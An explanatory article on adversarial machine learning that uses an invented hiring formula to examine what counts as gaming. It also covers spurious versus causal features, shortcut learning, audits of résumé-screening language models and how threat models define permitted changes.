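# Spurious features, threat models and the definition of gaming in adversarial machine learning

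## The basic ideas of classification, attack and gaming

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems go wrong, and how to build systems that withstand these attempts. Many of these systems produce a score that stands for something else. A spam filter's score stands for whether a message is junk, and an essay-marking program's score stands for how well a student writes. People with a stake in the score can often change it without changing what it stands for, which is commonly called gaming. It can be hard to say which cases count as gaming, because the answer depends on which evidence is genuine and on what the person being judged could have changed, and people often leave both unstated. This raises the question of whether a classifier by itself can be described as "easy to game".

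### A classifier and its parts

A company might use a program to screen applicants for software jobs. For each applicant, the program receives three facts: hours of programming practice in the past year, number of contributions to open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and improve), and university. Together these facts are the input, and each one is a feature, meaning any measurable property of an input that a model can use for prediction. The company wants to know whether the applicant can program well enough to do the job. This is the target, written $Y$, and it is not part of the input.

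A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define classification as predicting which of a set of discrete categories an input belongs to. Here there are two, "invite" and "reject". Many classifiers first compute a score and then compare it with a cut-off. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the company's program uses

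$$s = \frac{\text{hours}}{100} + \frac{\text{contributions}}{10} + 2u,$$

where $u$ is 1 if the applicant names a university on the company's list and 0 otherwise, and that it invites everyone with a score of 5 or more.

The weights in such a formula come from training data, which consists of records of past applicants, each labeled with the right answer. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The label is usually a stand-in too. If the company used managers' ratings after one year, and managers were generous to graduates of certain universities, the formula will give those graduates higher scores whether or not they program better.

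Accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier puts in the right category, normally measured on records not used in training. It describes how well the classifier does on people like the past applicants, who had never seen the formula. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) makes the general point that almost all data-mining methods assume the data miner's activities don't affect the process that produces the data.

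An applicant with 200 hours, ten contributions and a degree from an unlisted university scores 3, so she needs two more points. She could practise for another 200 hours, or simply write "400" on the form. She could also send twenty one-word spelling corrections to open-source projects, or pay for a weekend course at a listed university and enter that university's name. Each of these would bring her score to exactly 5, and the formula cannot distinguish between them.

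### Attacks on a working classifier

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input to make a trained, deployed classifier give a wrong answer, without changing the classifier itself. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. The altered input in an evasion attack is called an adversarial example, a term that researchers use in a broad and a narrow sense.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the broad sense of "adversarial example", which covers any input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The input can come from anywhere and look like anything, so an application for a person who does not exist would qualify. The target does not have to be a learned model either, since Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguise also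 fool hand-written rules and human judges.

The narrow sense requires a small change to an input that the classifier had classified correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe small but worst-case perturbations of examples from a dataset. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this sense, and opens with a picture $x$ of a panda and an altered copy $\tilde{x}$. The distance $\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert$ is tiny and the two pictures look the same to a person, but the network classifies the copy as the wrong animal.

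The idea of a "small" change has a fairly natural meaning for pictures but hardly any for job applications. It is unclear whether going from 200 to 400 hours is a small change, or whether listing a new university is, even though that changes only one field of the form.

Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns* that the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be changed as little as possible. Minimal changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a classifier is, but an attacker who can make larger changes has good reason to do so, because the classifier will then give a wrong answer with more confidence. The available evidence on real attackers fits this view. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers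 found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks that need no mathematics, such as cropping, masking and blurring.

Gaming by the applicant and a mistake by the classifier usually occur together, but they are separate. For example, an applicant who can already do the job might lie about her hours because the formula undervalues her. This is gaming, because the lie raises her score without changing her skill, but it also leads the classifier to correctly accept her when it would otherwise have wrongly rejected her.

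### Spam filters and image classifiers

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004 and to spam. Dalvi and colleagues worked with naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam filters, which counts how often each word turns up in junk and in legitimate mail and adds up the evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legitimate})}$$

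Here $x$ is the message and each $x_i$ records whether a particular word occurs in it. Words more common in spam raise the sum, words more common in legitimate mail lower it, and the filter blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. A spammer who needs the word "free" can exploit this by keeping it and adding harmless words, starting with those that most strongly indicate legitimate mail, until the sum drops below the threshold.

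Dalvi and colleagues simulated such a spammer, who knew the filter completely, gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost one unit for each added word, so it was worth adding up to 20 words. Their test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Accuracy is a poor measure of the attack's effect because most of the mail was legitimate. By the paper's error counts, accuracy fell only from about 97% to about 83%.

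They also built a filter that predicted which messages this spammer would alter, and how. It missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before the attack. This recovery depends on knowing the spammer's costs and methods. When the two sides kept playing, spammers filled their messages with "good" words, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, spammers dropped them, and the words became good again.

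Spam filters of this kind are linear, meaning they add up separate contributions from separate features. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which combine features in more complicated ways, would be safer. Biggio and Roli describe a case from 2013 in which the makers of a detector for malicious PDF files attacked their own nonlinear classifier as aggressively as they could. The attack succeeded with 0.025% of the files, and they credited the nonlinearity, but the attack they used was suited to linear classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), work that first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the classifier's score, which shows how fast the score changes as each feature changes. They found that PDF malware detectors were easy to evade. The makers of the first detector later used the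 gradient attack themselves and confirmed that such detectors were vulnerable. The 0.025% success rate therefore applied only to the original attack and was not evidence that the classifier would resist a better one.

The image strand began separately, with people who had no wish to evade anything. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They took a picture $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ to the pixels that made the network $f$ give that label:

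$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,$$

with every pixel kept within its legal range. By Biggio and Roli's account they expected to see the object or its background change visibly. The changes turned out to be almost invisible. In one set of pictures, all of which the network had recognised correctly, it called every altered copy an ostrich.

Tailored changes harm a classifier far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero with tailored changes whose typical size was about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 1 made the digits barely readable to people, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Many of the tailored images also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data, so the weakness was not due to one unlucky training run.

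Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Gilmer and colleagues class adversarial examples as an instance of this law.

### What a charge of gaming needs

Examples from both strands are easy to judge because the true class stays the same. An advertisement with twenty extra words is still an advertisement, and a photograph with invisible noise still shows the same object. The job applicant is a harder case. If gaming means changing the score without a matching change in the target, then one must specify the score, the target and the permitted changes before calling anything gaming.

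Here, "permitted" changes are those we assume a person can make, whether or not they are honest, so they can include lying. In security research, the list of permitted changes is part of a threat model, a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The applicant gains two points for her twenty spelling corrections because the company's formula counts contributions. If the formula left contributions out, the same corrections would gain her nothing. They would still tidy the documentation, but they wouldn't be gaming, even if she had hoped to game the program.

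The list of actions open to applicants matters just as much. While applicants report their own hours, they can gain points by overstating them. Suppose the company then takes the hours from a supervised log that nobody can falsify. Applicants can now raise the number only by practising, and if practice teaches people to program, the target rises along with the score. The formula, its weights and its accuracy on old records are unchanged, but applicants can no longer game it through their hours. The university feature could become easier to game if the list grew. If only a full degree counts, an applicant in mid-career can do almost nothing to change that feature, however poor a sign of skill it may be. Once weekend courses count, it could offer the easiest two points on the form.

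In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, a spammer who could add up to 20 words to each message got all 481 messages past the ordinary filter. When the limit was 200 extra characters instead, 477 got through. When the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms, 408 got through, though for that test the researchers also changed how the filter represented a message.

The list of permitted changes is useless at either extreme. If it is empty, nobody can game any program. If it includes every change, an applicant can submit a stronger candidate's form as her own, and any formula that gives different scores to different forms will fail. Accusing a person of gaming only requires naming the change she made, but the claim that "this classifier is easy to game" is incomplete until it specifies a range of changes.

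Whether this is gaming also depends on the target. If the company wants programming skill, the twenty spelling corrections are gaming, because they don't improve her skill. If the company instead looks after a large open-source project and wants people who will do small, dull repairs to other people's code, the same corrections are not gaming, because they are the work it wants done. The form, the score and the effort are the same in both cases.

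The standard mathematics of attacks does not settle this point. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, sets the attacker's problem beside that of a student applying to college, who may misreport some facts about herself or spend money on others, for instance on preparation for an admissions test. For the student who spends, he writes two conditions:

$$c(\delta) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) = 1.$$

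The student's change $\delta$ to her features must cost no more than her budget $\epsilon$ and must get her admitted. The same two conditions, with a different measure of cost, apply to a malware author who alters a file to evade a detector. Neither condition includes $Y$, so they don't distinguish test preparation that makes the student better at mathematics from preparation that only makes her better at the test.

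## What makes a feature genuine or spurious

To distinguish preparation that teaches mathematics from preparation that only teaches the test, we need to know how each feature is connected to the target. The weights in the hiring formula don't show this, because they reflect how strongly each feature was associated with good ratings in the company's records, and a feature can be associated with good ratings for different reasons.

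### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each quantity of interest and an arrow wherever one quantity directly influences another. Suppose the following about applicants for software jobs. Practice makes them better at programming, so an arrow runs from practice to skill. Skilled applicants find open-source work easy and enjoyable, so an arrow runs from skill to contributions. Attending a listed university doesn't improve anyone's skill, but people who grew up with a computer and good teachers are more likely to get into one and to program well. Arrows therefore run from background to both university and skill, but there is no arrow between university and skill.

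In this graph, practice is a causal feature because changing it changes skill, the target. Contributions are a symptom, meaning an effect of skill. University is a spurious feature because it predicts skill only through a common cause.

The graph is an assumption that people could reasonably dispute, since real universities do teach programming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) also uses a software company that screens applicants as its running example, and it considers the open-source arrow in both directions. An applicant who contributes more becomes more skilled if contributing builds skill, but not if skill leads to contributions, and the company's records could look the same in both cases.

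A structural causal model adds an equation for each node:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{background} &:= \varepsilon_1\\
\text{practice} &:= \varepsilon_2\\
\text{skill} &:= \text{practice} + \text{background} + \varepsilon_3\\
\text{contributions} &:= \text{skill} + \varepsilon_4\\
\text{university} &:= \text{background} + \varepsilon_5
\end{aligned}$$

Each $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that influences the quantity on that line. The units are arbitrary, and "university" means the university's selectivity. The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and never the reverse.

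An intervention replaces one line with a fixed value and leaves the other lines unchanged. If we set contributions to 30 for everyone, nobody's skill changes, because the line for skill doesn't include contributions. If we set practice to a higher value, skill goes up, and contributions go up with it. Changing the university changes nothing else in the model.

Observing a value and setting it can therefore support very different conclusions. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that half of all applicants are skilled, and that 80% of the skilled ones have at least ten contributions, against 10% of the others. Write $C=1$ for "at least ten contributions" and $Y=1$ for "skilled". Then

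$$P(Y=1 \mid C=1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(C=1)) = 0.5.$$

The left-hand figure is the share of skilled people among those who have ten contributions. The right-hand figure is the share we would find if we gave everybody ten contributions, which is the share of skilled people among all applicants. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that records alone, however many, cannot in general yield the "do" figure. One also needs assumptions about the causal structure.

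### Three tests and who uses them

Researchers have at least three tests for whether a feature is genuine. A feature passes the statistical test if its link with the target holds in other settings, the causal test if changing the feature changes the target, and the human test if a competent person would accept the feature as a reason for the decision.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 machine-learning papers by their grounds for calling a correlation spurious. A paper could have more than one. The most common was the statistical test, used in 126 papers (44%), which wanted models to use correlations that carry over to unseen data. Versions of the human test were also common, with 104 papers (36%) objecting that the feature was irrelevant to the task and 53 (18%) that a person would not use it. Only 12 papers (4%) relied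 on a causal definition. In 80 papers (28%), the objection was that the correlation was harmful, which can be a good reason to refuse a feature even if it is genuine. For example, mentions of minority groups do correlate with online abuse, because those groups are frequent targets of it, but a filter that uses this correlation will also block innocent mentions.

The 4% is surprisingly low given that the textbook definition is causal. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is coincidental or comes from an outside variable, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from this definition. Bell and Wang attribute the low figure to a practical constraint. Training data is a fixed snapshot of the world, so researchers can't intervene on it, but they can easily try a model on a different dataset.

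The causal test fits better in strategic classification, the study of decision rules to which people adapt. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank predicting whether borrowers will repay. Income affects repayment, while education may predict it only because education and repayment both depend on social and economic background. They count efforts to change features like education as gaming, because these change the bank's prediction without affecting repayment.

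For the hiring formula, under the graph above, the tests come out as follows.

| Feature | Does the link hold in other settings? | Does changing it change skill? | Would a competent recruiter accept it as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of practice | Yes, wherever practice teaches people to program | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source contributions | Yes, until people contribute in order to get hired | No | Usually |
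| University | Only where admissions favour the same backgrounds | No | Recruiters disagree |

The recruiter accepts contributions as evidence of skill because they are an effect of it. A doctor likewise suspects an infection when a patient has a high temperature, though cooling the thermometer would not cure the infection. The human test is mostly about what we can infer from a feature, while the causal test is about what happens when someone changes it.

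The statistical and causal tests can also give different results when a feature and the outcome it predicts share a common cause. Bell and Wang use the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tides fairly well and will probably continue to do so, even though changing the brightness would not affect the tides. A forecaster loses nothing by using brightness as long as nobody shines artificial light on the light meter.

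Fokoué treats the statistical and causal tests as the same test. In one proof, he treats as causal any feature whose link with the target is the same in every environment. But if skill were equally common in every city and people contributed for fun, contributions would be an equally good sign of skill everywhere without causing it. The inference is safe only if the environments include some where people change their contributions directly, and making sure of that already means applying the causal test.

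The human test can also fail, because people accept bad reasons and overlook good ones. Bell and Wang point out that in medicine we may want a program to do better than people, and that such a program might need features no doctor would think of. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

Even practice, which passes all three tests, is less secure than the table suggests, because the formula receives only the number that the applicant wrote on a form. That number depends on both her practice and her honesty. Practising for another 200 hours makes her a better programmer, but writing "400" in the box without the extra practice does not. Whether changing the feature changes the target therefore depends on how she changes it.

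### How an informative symptom loses its value

With the invented figures above, a company that invited exactly the applicants with ten or more contributions would be right about 85% of them. This rule is good by ordinary standards, although it uses only a symptom.

Now suppose that applicants learn the rule, and half of the unskilled ones without contributions submit ten spelling corrections each. Skilled people then make up 59% of those with ten contributions, down from 89%, and the rule classifies 62.5% of applicants correctly. If all the unskilled applicants do this, the share falls to 44%, below the share of skilled people among all applicants. Having ten contributions is then slight evidence against skill, and the only applicants without them are skilled.

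The old records contain no warning of this. The link between contributions and skill was real and strong, and it had nothing to do with chance or a common cause. It depended on people having no reason to contribute other than the usual ones. (Researchers call a feature non-robust if it predicts well on ordinary data and stops doing so once an adversary makes the permitted changes.)

A causal feature may be much less informative than a symptom. If practice accounts for only a small part of the differences in skill, a formula that uses only supervised hours will be hard to game but often wrong. A company that drops every symptom for fear of gaming loses accuracy immediately, though gaming might never have caused it any loss.

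### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location.

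At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicates which rule the researchers had in mind. The usual way of testing a classifier doesn't help either, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and all three rules pass.

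A well-documented medical case, though its networks are now old, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new X-rays from both and from a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

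The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled set. A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. According to Bell and Wang, one clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals.

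Perhaps the strongest evidence is that the pooled network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Much of the 0.931 must therefore have come from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues then built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how many of the cases came from each hospital. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. Making the rates very unequal raised its score on home data but not in Indiana. The Indiana set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885). The researchers also could not fully assess what else differed between the hospitals.

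### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version of the demand that some piece of information should make no difference. Let $Z$ be that information, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

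$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

apart from cases that have probability zero. The condition is "counterfactual" because it compares the actual input with one that never existed.

Let $Z$ be the university that an applicant names on the form. The hiring formula is not invariant to $Z$, because the term $2u$ adds two points for naming a listed university. Without that term, the formula would be invariant to $Z$. Now suppose that $Z$ is the university she actually attended, and that some universities run open-source clubs. If she had gone elsewhere, she might have made fewer contributions, so her score could differ even without the term $2u$.

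The definition does not include the target $Y$. An analyst must first decide what should make no difference, and the condition then states that decision exactly. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which dependences are spurious is a "problem-specific judgement".

Nobody can check this condition directly, because nobody can observe the same applicant with two different educations. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in observed data, which depend on the direction of causation. In one example, a program predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The rating influences the text, and genre shouldn't matter. If the predictor is invariant, then among films with the same rating its predictions have the same distribution in every genre, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. In another example, a program predicts how many readers will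 find a product review helpful. Here the text influences the target, and the tone of the review shouldn't matter. If tone and helpfulness share a common cause, such as the type of product, and the data is not a selected sample, an invariant predictor gives the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews overall, written $f(X) \perp Z$.

These conditions are generally incompatible. An analyst who gets the causal direction backwards may train a model to meet the wrong condition, which may discard useful information. Even a predictor that meets the right condition can fail to be invariant.

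### Reliance on spurious features in recent models

Recent audits mostly change one feature and record whether the score moves. This shows that a model uses the feature, but whether the feature is spurious also depends on the target. *Prestige over merit* (2025) randomised the prestige of authors' institutions in a simulated peer review by a language model, so prestige carried no information about the quality of the papers in the experiment. An editor could still argue that prestige is informative in real life. The model had apparently learned such a link, since the CVs it generated for researchers at less prestigious institutions had fewer publications and citations.

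Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, avoid this difficulty by fixing the target themselves. They invented 102 candidates, each with a set level of competence, for 17 occupations. They wrote five versions of each candidate's résumé, including a wordier one and one in the smooth style of AI-edited prose. An automatic check threw out versions that changed the facts. Six small language models then scored each résumé separately. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs, but 29.6% of its pairwise decisions changed when only the presentation changed. Across the six models, this rate ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

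A changed decision is not necessarily a wrong one, since it may correct an earlier mistake. Some of the pairs also consist of equally strong candidates, and there a tiny change in score is enough to alter the decision. Two simple word-matching programs changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions, but picked the stronger candidate less than half the time. (The rewrites kept many of the key phrases, which favoured word-matching.)

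*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four larger open-weight models on 210 résumés. When comparing two résumés, the models chose the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. With Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the stronger résumé won less than half the time when it came first. Position fails all three tests, but an applicant can exploit it only if she controls the order of the files. The audit found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes. Scores differed sharply within some individual pairs (55 and 78 in one case), but the researchers picked these out afterwards, so they are weak evidence of a pattern.

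*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 124 kinds of misleading cue in images, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather. OpenAI's o3 model answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50.0% of those about synthetic pictures containing such a cue, where guessing would get 40.7%. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. The researchers started from another model's errors and kept only cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models, so the results show that the weakness exists but give little idea of how often it matters.

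In the terms used here, an umbrella is a symptom of rain, though Yang and colleagues call it spurious. It is usually a helpful clue, which may explain why further training on such pictures lowered a smaller model's overall performance by about 14%, even though it raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of cue from 35.2% to 78.4%. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) call any non-causal statistical link spurious, and similarly prove that using such links in a form of regression can improve predictions on data like the training data.

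Outsiders often can't tell where a model learned an association. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on associations between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area. It calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because it could not confirm that these models had trained on the dataset in question.

### Whether "spurious" depends on the task and the population

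Bell and Wang argue that whether a feature is spurious usually depends on what a developer or user wants, and they object to treating spuriousness as a property of the data. For example, the metal token on the X-rays may be the best feature in the image for a clerk who has to return misplaced X-rays to the right hospital. Even for detecting pneumonia, the token would help a program that only served those two hospitals, as long as their patient populations stayed the same.

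This objection applies especially to the statistical test. Any correlation fails in some imaginable population, so no feature would be genuine if genuine features had to work everywhere. Researchers must therefore have particular settings in mind, but Bell and Wang found that they rarely name them. The human test similarly requires choosing which people to consider, because people differ. Psychologists have found substantial differences between societies even in visual perception.

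Even if all of this is true, the matter need not be arbitrary. Once the company has named a target, a population and a way of changing the feature, the causal question has an answer, and the company can get it wrong. For example, moving the token does not cause pneumonia at any hospital, regardless of what the developer wants.

Veitch and colleagues also specify the settings, in which the causal relations and the overall distribution of the target stay the same but the common causes or the selection of the data may differ. This lets them show that, under some further conditions, the invariant predictor with the smallest expected error in the training setting is also the best invariant predictor in all the others. A predictor that isn't invariant might still have a smaller error in some of them.

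This reply relies on knowing the causal graph, which can vary between populations. Beginners may learn a lot from contributing to open-source projects, while experts learn almost nothing. The company could test this for its own applicants by choosing trainees at random, having them contribute for six months, and comparing their skill with that of the rest. If the contributors were more skilled, contributing would be a cause of skill in that population, at least for the kind of work they had done. If they had spent the six months writing new features, the experiment would show very little about the effect of making twenty spelling corrections.

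## Threat models and the changes they permit

How a person changes a feature can affect whether the target changes too, so an analyst needs to know which changes people could make. Security researchers list these changes in a threat model, along with the adversary's goals and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of a defence because it specifies the conditions under which the designers claim the defence works.

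### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

An attack is untargeted if the adversary wants any wrong answer, such as any label other than "cat" for a picture of a cat. It is targeted if she wants a particular wrong answer, such as "dog". In many applications, only one kind of error is useful to her. A malware author wants a detector to classify a harmful program as harmless and gains nothing when it flags a harmless one. Likewise, the only error that helps a job applicant is a mistaken "invite".

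Researchers usually call an adversary white-box if she knows the whole classifier, including its weights, and black-box if she doesn't. A black-box adversary may still be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, find these labels too coarse for comparing attacks on image classifiers. They record separately what an attacker knows about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. For example, an applicant might know which three facts the hiring formula uses but not their weights, or she might have a list of past applicants and the decisions they received.

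It is unclear how much an adversary loses by not knowing the model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from a survey of published attacks that knowing the training data or procedure can largely make up for not knowing the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests under realistic conditions in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

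Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except perhaps a small secret. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. The weights of the hiring formula would be a poor secret because the company can't easily change them without making the formula less accurate, and applicants could estimate them by comparing their results.

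The order in which the attacker and defender act also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit to a method first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train on them. Most research on defences assumes that the defender publishes a classifier first and the attacker then studies it.

Capabilities are the actions the adversary can take. In an evasion attack she can change only the input, and a useful threat model also limits how she may change it.

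### The perturbation set and the robust objective

The perturbation set $\mathcal{P}(x)$ contains every input that an adversary may produce from the input $x$. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) define a threat model as the rule that assigns such a set to each image. A threat model can also assign a set to each job application. Suppose the applicant with 200 hours of practice, 10 contributions and a degree from an unlisted university can overstate her hours by up to 100 and submit up to five spelling corrections. Her perturbation set then contains every form with 200 to 300 hours, 10 to 15 contributions and the same university.

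Ordinary training looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Robust training has a different objective:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \ell\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

The inner part finds, for each example, the permitted change that makes the classifier do worst. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst losses over all examples, and the outer part chooses the classifier with the smallest average. Adversarial training approximates this by repeatedly searching for harmful changes and training the classifier to answer correctly on the changed examples. The label $y$ stays the same, so the objective assumes that no permitted change alters the right answer.

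In most work on images, the perturbation set is a norm ball:

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \{x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon\}$$

A norm measures the size of a change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The value of $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p=\infty$, it is the biggest change to any single number in the input. With $p=2$, it is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. Researchers also write $p=0$ for the number of features changed, which is the kind of limit that applies when a spammer may alter up to 20 words.

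CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Jordan and colleagues give the usual limit for it as 8/255 with $p=\infty$. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and the adversary may raise or lower every value by up to 8. She can therefore change the whole picture, but only slightly at any point.

Norm balls are easy to work with, but they match human perception poorly. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes almost every pixel's value, so the distance is usually large. Making $\epsilon$ bigger doesn't solve this. Gilmer and colleagues show pictures equally far from an original, where some look almost the same as the original and others look obviously damaged.

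The choice of permitted changes also affects what a classifier learns to resist. Jordan and colleagues trained some networks against small changes to pixel values and others against small geometric distortions. Each kind of network remained vulnerable to the changes it had not been trained against.

### Threat models and falsifiable claims

A scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment could contradict it. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a threat model often cannot be tested scientifically, because claims about it tend to be either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

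The hiring company might announce that its formula resists manipulation. If a critic then shows that a weekend course adds two points, the company can reply that it never meant to include courses. It could answer every later example the same way, so no experiment would ever count against the claim. If the company instead accepts every change as a fair test, the critic can refute the claim at once by submitting a stronger candidate's form under her own name, but nobody learns much about the formula in either case.

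Suppose the company says that no applicant who scores below 3.5 can get an invitation by overstating her hours by up to 100 and adding as many as five contributions. A single form could disprove this claim.

A stated threat model also limits which attacks can refute a defence. If designers claim that their defence withstands changes of up to 1.5 in the $p=2$ norm, Carlini and colleagues say that an attack that makes a larger change does not refute the claim, even if the change is tiny by another measure. Such an attack may still show that the defence has little practical use.

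This argument does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. Some researchers use adversaries to find out how a system might fail in rare conditions, or to compare machine perception with human perception. Carlini and colleagues say that these researchers need a threat model too.

### Five action spaces and a boxing pirate

Gilmer and colleagues wanted threat models that describe plausible attackers, so they classified the inputs an attacker might be free to submit. They call each class an action space. In one of their examples, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid for it, while an automatic detector scans for copies of the broadcast. The table shows what each action space would let him send.

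| Action space | What an attacker may submit | What the pirate could send |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | The broadcast with invisible changes to its pixels |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | The same match, visibly cropped or with a wide border |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | Any normal-looking video, including a cookery programme |
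| Content-constrained input | Anything that contains the required kind of content | Any boxing match he likes |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Three hours of random noise |

Gilmer and colleagues put the pirate who streams a match in the content-preserving class. His viewers want to watch that particular match and will put up with an obvious border to see it for free. Researchers who tested a piracy detector only with invisible changes would miss the cropped and re-filmed copies that pirates use.

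The less restrictive classes don't describe the pirate well either. The cookery programme and the noise would both get past the detector, correctly, because they are not copies of the match, but nobody would watch them. The pirate's limits come mostly from his own aim, which is to deliver the fight.

Other attackers belong elsewhere in the table. A spammer must deliver an advertisement but can write it from scratch, so his input is content-constrained. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can show the camera anything. If people banned from a building try to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch, they need a disguise that looks like a normal face, so their input must be non-suspicious. If only one of them needs to get in, they can also choose who tries.

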